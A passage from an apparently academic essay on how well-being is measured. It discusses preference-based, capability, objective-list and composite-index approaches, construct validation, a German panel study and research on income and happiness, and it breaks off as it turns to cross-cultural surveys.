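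Researchers also have to decide which feelings and which stretches of time to ask about. The OECD's core set of three questions covers feelings with a single item, the respondent's average pain over the past seven days. A country whose people became more joyful without having less pain would show no improvement on it. The longer set covers how happy, worried, calm and sad people felt "yesterday", with five more items if there is space. One person's yesterday may be untypical, so the answers can describe a population's feelings but are a poor guide to how any one respondent's life is going. For the same reason, the OECD advises against using these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

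### Preference satisfaction

Economists can use willingness to pay to compare people's lives as a whole. Decancq and Neumann explain a measure called *equivalent income*, which combines income with other things people care about. A person's equivalent income is the income at which they would be just as satisfied as they are with their actual situation, if everything else in their life were at a reference level, such as perfect health.

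Suppose Maria earns €2,500 a month and is in poor health, while Jonas earns €2,000 and is in fair health. Maria would give up €1,000 a month to be perfectly healthy. Jonas cares less about health and would give up only €300. With perfect health as the reference level, Maria's equivalent income is €1,500 and Jonas's is €1,700, so Jonas is better off by this measure.

An economist could also compare them at Maria's level of health. Her equivalent income is then the €2,500 she actually earns. If Jonas would accept her poor health in return for an extra €200 a month, his equivalent income is €2,200, and Maria is now better off, although nobody's preferences have changed. Decancq and Neumann say that the reference level depends on the value judgments of whoever makes the comparison, and that it seems natural to choose a condition that everybody aspires to.

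Another method uses people's attitudes to risk. Economists can construct a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function from someone's choices between gambles. They then choose two lives, perhaps extreme poverty and the best life available, to score 0 and 1 for everybody. A cautious person's function gives a middling life a higher score than a bold person's does, so which of two people ranks higher can depend on their attitudes to risk. Economists disagree about whether those attitudes should affect how well off someone is judged to be. Decancq and Neumann also call the choice of the two fixed lives a value judgment.

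All these methods assume that getting what you prefer is good for you, whatever it feels like. They rate a miserable workaholic as doing well if he prefers promotion to everything he gives up for it. They may also rate a housewife as doing well if she has stopped wanting what she cannot have. John Rawls imagined someone whose considered wish is to count blades of grass, and many philosophers doubt that such a life would go well even if it fully satisfied the wish.

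Economists try to avoid such results by selecting "clean" preferences. Decancq and Neumann count only well-informed opinions about the good life, because actual choices include mistakes. These opinions are hard to find, because data on choices include the same mistakes and people struggle with hypothetical questions about trade-offs among many things. As *Well-being and Philosophy of Science* reports, economists now widely recognize that only some preferences reveal what really matters to people. Finding those preferences takes psychological and cultural knowledge, and perhaps conversation with those people.

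Railton would say that correcting a preference can be a factual matter, as it was when Lonnie craved milk. But the workaholic may know exactly how many evenings he is missing. If so, an economist who excludes his preference as unclean needs some view of what is worth wanting, because there is no factual error to correct.

### Capabilities

Researchers can seldom observe the options people don't take, so measures of capability, such as the Human Development Index, mostly record what people have achieved. An index that recorded only how much people eat would give the same score to both people in Sen's example, one who chooses to fast and one who starves because they can't get food, although the capability view was developed partly to distinguish such cases.

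Sen developed the capability view in response to the use of income as a measure of well-being. People differ in how well they can turn money into the things they care about. A wheelchair user may need far more money than a neighbor to get around the same town. Decancq and Neumann recall that Sen called reducing well-being to resources "resource fetishism". The capability view also deals well with the adapted housewife, because her lack of freedom counts against her well-being however cheerful she is.

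Measuring well-being by capabilities assumes that real options are good for people even when they get little from them. This is less plausible for someone who has health, money and education but is too depressed to enjoy them, or for a contented nun whose vows have closed off most of the lives she might have led. The nun may think she is better off for having fewer options.

Someone must also decide which capabilities count, since everyone can do many trivial things. Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list and would leave the selection to public reasoning. That may be the fairest procedure, but people who lose the debate would still be assessed by a standard they reject.

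### Objective lists

Official statisticians often work with something like an objective list. *UNECE Issues Guidelines to Measure Well-being Beyond GDP*, a news item from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), describes guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe that name ten key dimensions of well-being, including health, housing, knowledge and skills, physical safety and social connections. Subjective well-being, which covers people's own feelings and judgments, is one of the ten.

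For such a list to define well-being, each entry must be good for people in itself. Statisticians can also include things that are a means to something else, which is presumably why they include housing. But then they need a view of what those things are a means to.

Critics of objective lists often appeal to the contented couch potato, who gets what he wants and enjoys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on an Aristotelian view he is not doing well, because he is not exercising his human capacities. A hedonist will say that he is doing well and the list is wrong. The workaholic raises a different problem, because he does well on accomplishment but badly on relationships, and a list alone cannot determine how well he is doing overall.

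### Combining several dimensions into one score

A statistical office can avoid that problem by publishing a "dashboard", a separate figure for each dimension. Decancq and Neumann point out that a dashboard allows a firm comparison of two people only when one of them is worse off in every dimension, which is rare when there are many dimensions. To rank everybody, the office needs a composite index, and most such indices fit one formula:

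I = [w₁·f₁(x₁)^β + w₂·f₂(x₂)^β + … + wₘ·fₘ(xₘ)^β]^(1/β)

Here x₁ to xₘ are the person's results in the different dimensions, such as monthly income or years of schooling. The formula leaves the office with three choices:

- *Transformation.* The functions f₁ to fₘ convert euros, years and other units to a common scale. They can also make each additional euro count for less than the one before.
- *Weights.* The numbers w₁ to wₘ give the relative importance of the dimensions. In the example below they add up to 1.
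- *Substitutability.* The number β controls how far a good result in one dimension can make up for a bad result in another. When β is 1, the index is an ordinary weighted average. As β approaches 0, the index becomes a geometric mean, in which low scores are harder to offset and a single zero brings the whole index to zero.

Suppose an office has scored income and health from 0 to 1. Life P has 0.9 for income and 0.3 for health, while life Q has 0.5 for income and 0.6 for health. Four reasonable ways of combining the scores give these results:

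| Method | Life P | Life Q | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.55 | P |
| Simple average, weight of 0.6 on health | 0.54 | 0.56 | Q |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.52 | 0.55 | Q |
| Square root of income, then simple average | 0.62 | 0.65 | Q |

With a simple average, Q overtakes P once the weight on health rises above four-sevenths, or about 0.57. With equal weights, Q overtakes P once β falls below about 0.36. No fact about the two lives determines what the weight or β should be. The Human Development Index switched from a simple average to a geometric mean in 2010, so its publishers have changed their view of how far income can make up for poor health.

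Weighting every dimension equally is also a choice, because it implies that a tenth of a point of income is worth exactly as much as a tenth of a point of health. Some researchers use an algorithm to set the weights. A common one is principal component analysis, which finds the combination of dimensions that accounts for the most variation in the data. It gives little weight to a dimension that varies independently of the others, however much that dimension matters to people. Decancq and Neumann quote the economist Andrea Brandolini's warning against "entrusting a mathematical algorithm with a fundamentally normative task".

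An index also applies the same weights to everyone. The simple average ranks P above Q even if the person living Q would hate to swap it for P, and Decancq and Neumann call such comparisons paternalistic. Alexandrova's *Is Well-being a Number?* describes a more general objection. She compares well-being to a stew, in which the ingredients have to work together, so more of one does not always improve the dish. How much health or achievement is right for someone depends on their history and identity, and no rule for averaging across a population can allow for that.

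Alexandrova thinks this objection is basically sound when the aim is to measure an individual's well-being, all things considered, but she does not think it rules out measurement for particular groups. Unaccompanied refugee children differ from one another, but they generally need safety, sustenance and care. If they lack these, their well-being is very low, and researchers can measure that. The example is persuasive, partly because hardly anyone would disagree with the value judgment behind it.

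### How psychologists validate a questionnaire

Psychologists check their questionnaires by *construct validation*, which means testing whether the scores relate to other measures and facts as they would expect if the questionnaire measured what it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes how it works in research on well-being, with the Satisfaction With Life Scale as one example.

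1. *Researchers define the construct.* They may draw on philosophy, a dictionary or their own intuitions. In this case they decided that life satisfaction is a judgment about one's life, as opposed to a feeling.
2. *They choose questions and a way of scoring them.* Here they settled on five statements.
3. *They test whether the answers hang together.* Hundreds of people fill in the questionnaire, and the researchers use factor analysis to see whether a few underlying dimensions can account for the pattern of answers. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the original data, so Diener and colleagues concluded that the five statements measure one thing.
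4. *They compare the scores with other evidence.* Scores should correlate strongly with measures of similar things and weakly with measures of different things. The scale correlated more closely with other judgments of life than with measures of feeling or self-esteem. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, it also correlated at 0.43 with interviewers' ratings of how active they were and how oriented toward self-directed learning.

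A correlation of 0.43, which counts as adequate in this field, means the two sets of scores share about 18% of their variance. The comparison also involves a view of the good life, since staying active and wanting to learn are evidence of life satisfaction only if people tend to be satisfied with lives like that.

Alexandrova and Haybron think the method is sound in principle. They compare it to the history of measuring temperature, in which scientists improved their concept of temperature and their instruments by using each to correct the other. Validation can also settle disputes. Psychologists once reported that finding a coin, or seeing a person in a wheelchair, could greatly change how satisfied people said they were with their lives. According to *Well-being and Philosophy of Science*, later researchers could not replicate these effects, and life satisfaction judgments turned out to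 be much more stable than critics had claimed.

### The charge of theory avoidance

Alexandrova and Haybron argue that, in practice, construct validation avoids theory in two ways. First, researchers have no clear idea which correlations a good measure should show. If a new measure of well-being correlates with income, that might be evidence that the measure works, but the connection between income and well-being may be just what the researchers hoped to discover. Common sense is little help, since people commonly say both that money buys happiness and that it doesn't. Two measures could therefore give opposite results about whether money or friendship matters more and both pass the tests.

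Some researchers preferred questions about life as a whole to questions about feelings, because the answers were more sensitive to income, good government and freedom. But Diener and colleagues reported in 2010 that positive feelings correlated better with what they called psychosocial prosperity, which included having friends to count on, being treated with respect, learning new things and choosing how to spend one's time. One could argue that a good measure should follow these things. And if hedonism is true, the right conclusion from the same correlations may be that well-being does not depend very much on circumstances.

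Avoiding theory can also lead researchers to measure the wrong thing. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a popular mood questionnaire, has twenty items, including "enthusiastic", "alert", "attentive" and "strong". It leaves out joy, sadness, tranquility, anxiety and stress. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to remove those that added little statistically. Alexandrova and Haybron reply that serenity probably matters more to well-being than attentiveness does, however distinctive the correlations for "attentive" are. The method also depends on which moods have common English words.

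This is a strong argument against relying on factor analysis to choose items, because factor analysis finds words people use differently, and a mood can be statistically redundant but still important. The argument is weaker as a description of the whole field. Alexandrova and Haybron say they have not tried to document how common the problem is, and they allow that PANAS may still be a reasonable, if opaque, measure of well-being.

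Official practice partly supports their charge. The OECD selects its questions by their statistical properties, brevity, relevance to policy and consistency with existing surveys. None of these criteria directly concerns how important the thing measured is to a good life. Value judgments enter mainly through relevance to policy, since someone has to decide which outcomes policy should serve.

Alexandrova's *Well-being and Philosophy of Science* considers survey questions that seem poor on theoretical grounds but do well in statistical tests. Current practice keeps them because the tests come last. She suspects that this practice rests on an unstated view that respondents are the proper judges of their own well-being, so their pattern of answers should decide what counts. One possible reason for this view is that people know how they are doing, which psychologists and philosophers have challenged.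 Another is respect for people's judgments, but that is itself a value judgment, as Prinzing argued against Diener.

Alexandrova and Haybron propose a further test, which they call *normative validity*. A measure of happiness, for instance, should reflect whatever makes happiness important to well-being. They would like articles on validation to discuss this at least briefly, and they think it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being treats its construct as important. They expect philosophers to keep disagreeing about well-being, so the test will often not identify a single best measure. But it would at least require psychologists to state a value judgment that they now make without discussion.

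### Whether data can revise a theory of well-being

If psychologists adopted this remedy, they might still hope that the data would eventually show which theory of well-being is right. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (Lange and Grünbaum, 2023) argues that whether the data can show this depends on how one thinks theories of well-being should be developed.

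A *characterizing* theory says what well-being consists in, while an *associative* theory says only how things linked to well-being, such as good moods and health, relate to one another. Surveys can support or undermine an associative theory, but it is much less clear that they can do the same for a characterizing theory such as hedonism.

In Lange and Grünbaum's example, one group of researchers believes that students do well by developing their academic and reflective abilities, and measures this with questions about self-discovery. They predict that high scorers will spend a lot of time with friends and have fewer emotional problems than other students. But the high scorers spend less time with friends and are just as prone to depression and anxiety. Another group believes that well-being is a balance of positive over negative states, and its questionnaire correlates much better with life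 satisfaction, income and social life. By the logic of construct validation, the first group must eventually revise its theory or give good reasons for keeping it. If no result could count against the theory, passing the tests would be no reason to trust the measure.

Lange and Grünbaum call those who accept this reasoning methodological naturalists. They treat well-being like other subjects of scientific research, and are willing to give up an intuition about it if the evidence is strong enough. Methodological non-naturalists think that a theory of well-being must be tested against thought experiments and counterexamples. In their view, if you can imagine a person who is happy but deprived of basic needs, and you judge that this person is doing badly, you have an objection to hedonism, even if deprived people are usually unhappy. The philosopher Fred Feldman, for example, holds that even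 a perfected questionnaire about satisfaction with areas of life would measure the wrong thing.

Construct validation cannot answer such a critic, because it assumes that data can revise a theory of well-being, which the critic denies. Lange and Grünbaum consider two ways around this, but both take for granted what the non-naturalist denies. The first uses Alexandrova's distinction between high-level theories, such as hedonism, and mid-level theories about particular groups, such as children, and lets data revise only the mid-level ones. A hedonist of Feldman's type would reply that a theory of children's well-being has to follow from the correct general theory. The second appeals to the success of temperature measurement, where theory and instruments improved together. The non-naturalist can answer that temperature has no evaluative side, so its history is no guide to measuring well-being.

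Lange and Grünbaum end with a dilemma. Naturalists can defend the measurement of well-being, but many philosophers will say they neglect its normative side. Non-naturalists keep the normative side but cut philosophy off from science, so it seems that measures of well-being could not justifiably guide policy. This second conclusion is too pessimistic because, as Lange and Grünbaum allow, a non-naturalist who is convinced of hedonism by argument may be very positive about measures based on it. She can recommend mood surveys to a government and defend them with that argument, but she can't use correlations to convince someone who rejects it.

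The naturalists' position matters more to anyone who hopes to learn ethics from facts, because it is closer to Railton's. But it too requires evaluation as well as data. In the student example, the second questionnaire does better because its correlations are more "attractive", and somebody has to judge which correlations are attractive. Researchers who thought that a good student life was solitary and demanding would have seen the first group's results as a success. Naturalists can revise such expectations when other findings count against them, but this requires further judgments of the same kind. Statistics can show researchers that several of their judgments about the good life do not fit together, but the researchers still have to decide which one to give up.

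## Studies that measure the same people in several ways

Even if researchers cannot use statistics to choose a standard of well-being, it might not matter much which one they use. Plant's painter does well on one measure and badly on another, but the painter is invented. Real people who do badly on one measure may usually do badly on the others too. Researchers can test this by measuring each person in a large group in several ways and checking whether the results agree.

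### Who is worst off in Germany

Decancq and Neumann did this with the 2010 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey. They calculated five measures for each of 14,027 people aged 25 or over:

- *Income* is the household's monthly income after taxes and benefits, adjusted for the number of people living on it.
- *The composite index* combines income, health and whether the person is unemployed.
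- *Life satisfaction* is the person's own answer on a scale from 0 to 10.
- *Equivalent income* is income minus what the person would give up to be in perfect health and not unemployed. It is low for poor people, but also for someone with a decent income who would give up most of it to be well.
- *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility* uses the same preferences as equivalent income but adjusts for the person's attitude to risk.

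The researchers then picked out the worst-off 9.2% on each measure, to match the 9.2% of the population who had rated their life satisfaction at 4 or below. Only 0.87% were among the worst off on all five measures, while about 24% were among the worst off on at least one. If the same people had been worst off on every measure, both figures would have been 9.2%.

Income and life satisfaction agreed least. Only 2.04% of people were in the bottom group on both. Chance would put about 0.85% there (9.2% of 9.2%), so the two measures are related. Still, nearly four in five of the poorest people were not among the least satisfied. Across the whole sample, the rank correlation between income and life satisfaction was 0.25, where 1 would mean both measures rank everyone in the same order.

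The five groups also differ in what sort of people they contain:

| Worst off by | Monthly income | Unemployed | Disabled | Average age | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Whole sample) | €1,705 | 6% | 16% | 54 | 7.0 |
| Income | €619 | 33% | 18% | 54 | 5.8 |
| Composite index | €980 | 70% | 32% | 53 | 5.4 |
| Life satisfaction | €1,317 | 17% | 30% | 55 | 3.0 |
| Equivalent income | €1,125 | 24% | 59% | 63 | 5.2 |
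| Utility | €1,166 | 22% | 57% | 63 | 5.4 |

A government that wanted to help the worst off would therefore run quite different programs depending on the measure. If it used the composite index, it would mostly help people without jobs. If it used equivalent income, over half the people it helped would be disabled and over half would be pensioners. The least satisfied people have about three-quarters of the average income, and they stand out more for often feeling sad and thinking poorly of themselves than for their income.

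High correlations can hide such differences. The composite index and equivalent income have a rank correlation above 0.9 across the whole sample, high enough that researchers would normally feel free to use either. But only 5.02% of people are among the worst off on both, which is little more than half of the worst-off group on either measure. The index puts every unemployed person near the bottom, whereas equivalent income spreads them across the lower half of the population.

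Some of the disagreement must be random error. A person who rates their life a 4 one month might rate it a 5 the next and leave the bottom group, so even two good measures of the same thing would not overlap completely. But random error can't explain why one group is 70% unemployed and another is 17% unemployed.

### Value judgments made along the way

The German study also shows how many evaluations researchers still have to make after they have chosen a standard. The survey did not ask people how much income they would give up for better health, so Decancq and Neumann estimated it from life satisfaction. The simplest version of their model is:

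s = α + βy + γh + δu + ζz + ε

Here s is a person's life satisfaction, y is income, h is health, and u is 1 if the person is unemployed and 0 otherwise. The term z covers other characteristics, such as age, education, marital status and personality, α is a constant, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The ratio of γ to β gives the value of health in money. If one more point on the health index goes with the same rise in satisfaction as an extra €40 a month, the model implies that people would give up €40 a month for that point. The full version lets each extra euro or point of health count for less than the one before.

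Equivalent income depends on y, h and u but ignores everything in z. Putting a characteristic in z therefore means treating it as something that affects how people answer the question, not as part of how well their lives are going. Education could belong in either place, because it may be good for people, or it may raise their aspirations so that they give a lower score to an equally good life. The data cannot separate these effects. The study treats education as a "scaling factor" that affects people's answers and leaves it out of well-being, although schooling is one of the three dimensions of the Human Development Index.

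The model also assigns people the average preferences of their group, defined by sex, age and whether they live with a partner. A man of fifty who cares little about his health gets the same preferences as other men of his age and household type. Decancq and Neumann would have liked smaller groups, but they also defend the averaging as a way of "laundering" preferences that may be too idiosyncratic to have moral weight. This is a value judgment, and it is awkward because the measure's main attraction is that it respects each person's own idea of a good life.

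The weights in the composite index came from principal component analysis, the kind of algorithm that Brandolini warned against. Income got a weight of 0.41, employment 0.35 and health 0.24. Since each dimension runs from 0 to 1, losing a job lowers a person's score by 0.35, while going from perfect to the worst possible health lowers it by only 0.24. Few people would choose these weights if asked directly, but the weights largely explain why the index picks out the unemployed.

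The utility measure required a judgment about risk. The study used a general survey question about willingness to take risks and treated the more cautious half of the sample as risk-averse, which raised their scores relative to everyone else's.

The study is limited to one country and three dimensions of life, because the survey had no satisfactory data on others, such as social contact, safety and political freedom. Equivalent income is not independent of life satisfaction, since the preferences behind it come from satisfaction data. Some of the estimates are also hard to take literally. They imply that the people who are worst off by equivalent income would pay an average of €5,764 a month for perfect health, about five times their average income.

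These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but they do not obviously exaggerate the disagreement between the measures. Three of the five measures use the same three dimensions, which should make them more alike than measures built from different dimensions. Decancq and Neumann leave open how far their results generalize, though they cite earlier studies that found similarly low overlap in Peru, India and Russia.

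### Income and happiness

Alexandrova sometimes hears scientists say that happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of flourishing correlate so well that researchers can choose between them for convenience. In her post on The Brains Blog, she responds with a famous finding about income.

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. They also answered yes or no when asked whether they had experienced feelings such as enjoyment, sadness and stress during much of the previous day. Ladder ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same improvement. Feelings also improved with income,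 but only up to about $75,000 a year. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that "high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness". If that is right, someone who already earns $100,000 has a reason to seek a raise if well-being is judged by life evaluation, but not if it is judged by daily feelings.

A study with better measurement found no plateau at $75,000. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt. They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", and gave over 1.7 million reports. Average feeling rose with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

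Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why their results differed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalyzed the app data and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Their unhappiness lessened as income rose to about $100,000, but hardly at all beyond that, perhaps because money does little for heartbreak, bereavement or depression. Above $100,000, happiness kept rising at the same rate for people in the middle and rose faster for the happiest 30%.

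The earlier study missed this because it asked yes-or-no questions. People with high incomes scored 89% of the maximum for positive feelings, which left little room to score higher. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the questions to a dementia test that most healthy old people pass easily. The test can show how severe someone's dementia is, but not which of two healthy people has the sharper mind. The survey questions likewise measured unhappiness fairly well and happiness badly.

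Happiness may still plateau at a much higher income. The joint paper looked for a change at $100,000 because that was the old threshold adjusted for inflation. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, instead estimated the point of change from the same data. The best fit was between $175,000 and $250,000, and above that point happiness did not rise with income for either happy or unhappy people. But only about 9% of the sample had incomes of $250,000 or more, and Bennedsen calls for more research before anyone draws a firm conclusion. Killingsworth has since studied much richer people and found that happiness keeps rising even among millionaires, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine.

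Alexandrova's claim that money is "more or less important" depending on the construct is still true, but the difference is one of degree. In Killingsworth's data, income had a correlation of 0.17 with life satisfaction and 0.09 with feelings, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction and less than 1% of the variation in feelings. The two measures no longer imply opposite advice for someone on $100,000, and income matters much less to both than the public debate suggests. Median happiness differs by only about five points out of a hundred between people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

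This episode gives some support to psychologists who think better instruments will reduce the disagreements between measures. Better instruments may also reduce disagreements in comparisons between countries. Earlier studies, which also used yes-or-no questions about feelings, found that national income was strongly related to life satisfaction but only weakly to feelings. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, used questions with four possible answers in 33 European countries and found that national income was related to both.

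But better data also raised a new value question about whose happiness matters most. Above $100,000, extra income goes with greater happiness among happy people but hardly at all among the unhappiest, so whether it "makes people happier" depends on the answer. Kahneman and Deaton had already noted that not everyone thinks governments should try to make happy people happier, but that fewer people would object to reducing suffering.

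### Findings that hold on every measure

Someone who hopes to learn ethics from facts can concede all this and still reasonably reply that researchers could keep only robust findings, those that hold whichever standard they use. If loneliness is bad for people on a hedonist view, a life satisfaction view and every other view, nobody has to decide between the views before trying to reduce it. An AI system that learned only robust findings would not have taken any side. Haybron observes that theories of well-being broadly agree about which lives are better, which suggests there should be plenty of robust findings.

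The American telephone survey gives this reply considerable support. Kahneman and Deaton found that most of the characteristics they examined went with better results on both the ladder and all three measures of feeling, or with worse results on all four. In the figures below, a value of 1 means that a characteristic goes with as much improvement as a high income (a household income of at least $4,000 a month), and a negative value means that people with the characteristic do worse.

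| Characteristic | Ladder | Positive feelings | Sadness and worry | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent yesterday alone | −0.75 | −7.13 | −2.10 | −3.73 |
| Has had a chronic illness | −0.48 | −1.36 | −1.22 | −3.15 |
| Married | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Religion important in daily life | 0.35 | 1.16 | −0.02 | 1.21 |
| Children at home | −0.11 | 0.08 | −0.37 | −2.47 |
| College degree | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −1.93 |

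Isolation and illness clearly pass the test. Religion nearly passes, since religious people rate their lives more highly, have more positive feelings and report less stress, but are no less sad or worried than others. Parenthood fails because people with children at home report much more stress and somewhat more sadness and worry, but about as many positive feelings as people without. A college degree also fails, because graduates rate their lives more highly but are more stressed. These figures are correlations from 2008 and 2009, so they do not show that religion or children caused the differences.

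Newer research on unemployment shows more clearly that measures of well-being can disagree. Unemployment reliably goes with lower life satisfaction, often for years, but its effect on daily feelings is much less certain. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010) asked employed and unemployed people to reconstruct the previous day. The employed were more satisfied with their lives and felt better than the unemployed during similar activities. But once the researchers accounted for how long people spent on each activity, the two groups felt equally good on average, because the unemployed had more time for activities they enjoyed and work is among the activities people enjoy least.

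In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, An Hoang and Andreas Knabe describe a similar study with British time-use diaries. Employed people spent an average of more than five hours a day, weekends included, on work and commuting, and enjoyed their days less than unemployed people did. An AI trained only on those diaries would give little weight to helping an unemployed person find work, while one trained only on life satisfaction would rank unemployment among the worst things that can happen to someone.

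Comparisons between employed and unemployed people can mislead if the groups differ in other ways. *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2022) instead followed German jobseekers every month, starting while they still had jobs they were likely to lose. Among those affected by mass layoffs or plant closures, life satisfaction fell between the last month of work and the first month of unemployment. The study found no immediate effect on their feelings, which were sampled by phone, or on measures of "eudaimonic" well-being, which cover things such as purpose and autonomy. This last result is surprising because an influential theory by the psychologist Marie Jahoda holds that people suffer without work partly because they lose structure, social contact and a shared purpose.

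But the jobseekers had been expecting bad news, so some of the harm may have come before the study began. Lawes and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which unemployment lowered emotional well-being about as much as life satisfaction on average, though individual studies ranged from a large fall to a clear rise. Studies that ask people to recall several weeks tend to find more sadness among the unemployed than studies that ask about single days or moments. So whether the harm of unemployment counts as robust depends partly on which measure of feelings one trusts.

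### What agreement among measures can show

Findings about isolation and illness are reliable enough for many purposes, and it would be a mistake to ignore them because philosophers disagree about well-being. But the reply was that some findings hold on *every* standard of well-being, and researchers can only test that by comparing the measures they have.

Most of these measures are self-reports, so they can all miss the same thing. Suppose someone is happy only because they do not know about their partner's affairs. They are in a good mood and satisfied with their life, and they would probably say that it has meaning. They would score well on every questionnaire, but many philosophers would deny that they are doing well. The scores could also miss harms and benefits of religion. If knowledge is good for people in itself, as some objective-list theorists hold, a false religion could be bad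 for its followers in one respect even if it improved all their scores. A believer might object that the benefit of religion is closeness to God, which no survey measures.

Self-reports may also agree because the same person fills them all in. In the German data, life satisfaction had a rank correlation of 0.50 with how often people had felt happy rather than sad in the past four weeks. Decancq and Neumann could not tell whether feelings are an important part of life satisfaction or respondents had not clearly distinguished the questions. If respondents had not distinguished them, agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems.

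Researchers could add more standards to the comparison, but if they included every view, even the would-be king's, hardly any finding would be robust. So they have to decide which views are plausible, a choice that Alexandrova raised as an objection to Nagel's followers. A list of conditional findings can omit some views and still be neutral, but a robust finding can't, because it is supposed to hold whichever view is right, and it might not hold if the right view was left out.

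When comparing two people, some measures violate even the principle that more of every good thing is better. If Maria, who earns more than Jonas, were also healthier, but would still give up €1,000 a month for perfect health while he would give up only €300, Jonas would keep the higher equivalent income. He would therefore count as better off, despite being poorer and sicker. Decancq and Neumann regard the choice between respecting preferences and keeping this principle as one of the hard decisions in measuring well-being. The conflict does not arise within a single life, since Maria would be better off with more money or better health on either approach.

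Robust findings also do little to settle priorities. A city council might have enough money either to raise poor people's incomes or to provide company for isolated people. High income and company are both associated with better results on all four of Kahneman and Deaton's measures. But for positive feelings, spending the day alone is associated with a loss seven times as large as the gain associated with high income, while on the ladder the loss is smaller than the gain. The survey may exaggerate the sevenfold figure because it asked about company and feelings for the same day. Taken at face value, the figures would favor company on one measure and income on the other, so the council could not choose without deciding how much feelings matter compared with people's judgments of their lives.

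## Surveys of what people in different cultures count as well-being

The council in that example could ask residents how much each thing matters to them. If nearly everyone gave the same answer, its choice would hardly be controversial. Psychologists have put related questions to tens of thousands of people in dozens of countries, and found real disagreement about what makes a life go well, but less than the titles of their papers suggest.

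### Three differences between countries

Suppose people in one country rate their lives at 7 out of 10 on average, and people in another at 5.5. The second group may be less satisfied, perhaps because they are poorer or live in more danger. Or they may be equally satisfied but think a high number is boastful. They may also be less satisfied but still have good lives by their own standard, because they care more about peace in the family than about getting what they want.

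Two countries can differ in how well people fare, in how they answer survey questions, and in what they count as faring well, and they may differ in all three at once. Only the last is a disagreement about the standard of well-being, and a low average score is not evidence of it. A statistician who corrected perfectly for modest and boastful answers would know how satisfied people were in each country, but not whether satisfaction was what mattered to them.

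### What measurement invariance can detect

Psychologists look for differences in how people answer by testing for measurement invariance, the statistical condition under which a questionnaire works alike in different groups. They model a person's answer to each question as:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer and η is the person's level of the construct, such as life satisfaction, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when η rises by one point, the intercept τ is the answer to expect when η is zero, and ε is random error. Researchers fit the model to several countries and make increasingly strict assumptions about what the countries share:

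- *Configural invariance:* the same questions go together everywhere.
- *Metric invariance:* each question also has the same λ everywhere, so a given rise in satisfaction raises the answer by the same amount.
- *Scalar invariance:* each question also has the same τ everywhere, so equally satisfied people in different countries give the same answers on average.

Before they compare national averages, researchers usually want at least partial scalar invariance, which allows τ to differ for some of the questions.

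The test detects a difference in how people answer only if it affects some statements more than others. One of the five statements in the Satisfaction With Life Scale is that the respondent has so far gotten the important things they want in life. Suppose people in one country think it ungracious to agree, and mark this statement a point lower than equally satisfied people elsewhere. The test will show that their answers to it are out of line with their other four. But if modesty leads them to mark all five statements a point lower, nothing will be out of line, and the model's estimate of their satisfaction will be too low.

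The best evidence so far on this scale is fairly reassuring. In *Life satisfaction around the world*, Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers from 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages, and found partial scalar invariance in all but three national groups. By contrast, 10 of 11 earlier studies in a review they cite had supported only configural or metric invariance. They also found large differences between nations in average life satisfaction, and the invariance result makes these harder to dismiss as effects of translation or of one badly worded question.

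Joshanloo (2022), in *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences*, found full scalar invariance between groups in a sample of 5,369 Dutch people, and concluded that differences in their scores indicate "actual differences in life satisfaction". That is a reasonable conclusion about life satisfaction, but it is easy to misread as showing that the groups differ in well-being. It does not show this, because a scale can work the same way in every group and still measure something that people value differently. A questionnaire about punctuality might pass every test in Germany and Brazil without showing whether Germans or Brazilians think that being punctual is good for them.

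The test can even miss differences in how people judge their own lives. Swami and colleagues cite interviews in which Germans explained life satisfaction as meeting basic needs, such as having a place to live, while Chinese participants talked about good living conditions, such as a high income. In another study, elderly men in Britain mostly described life satisfaction as adjustment and contentment, while elderly men in India associated it more with closeness to their children. Differences like these may explain why some earlier tests failed. But because people answer the scale using their own criteria, it could also pass the test even if German and Chinese respondents had quite different lives in mind.

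### Which kind of happiness people idealize

In *Introduction to a Culturally Sensitive Measure of Well-Being*, Krys, Haas and colleagues (2022) directly asked 12,888 people in 49 countries what they count as well-being. About 85% were students, and their average age was 25.

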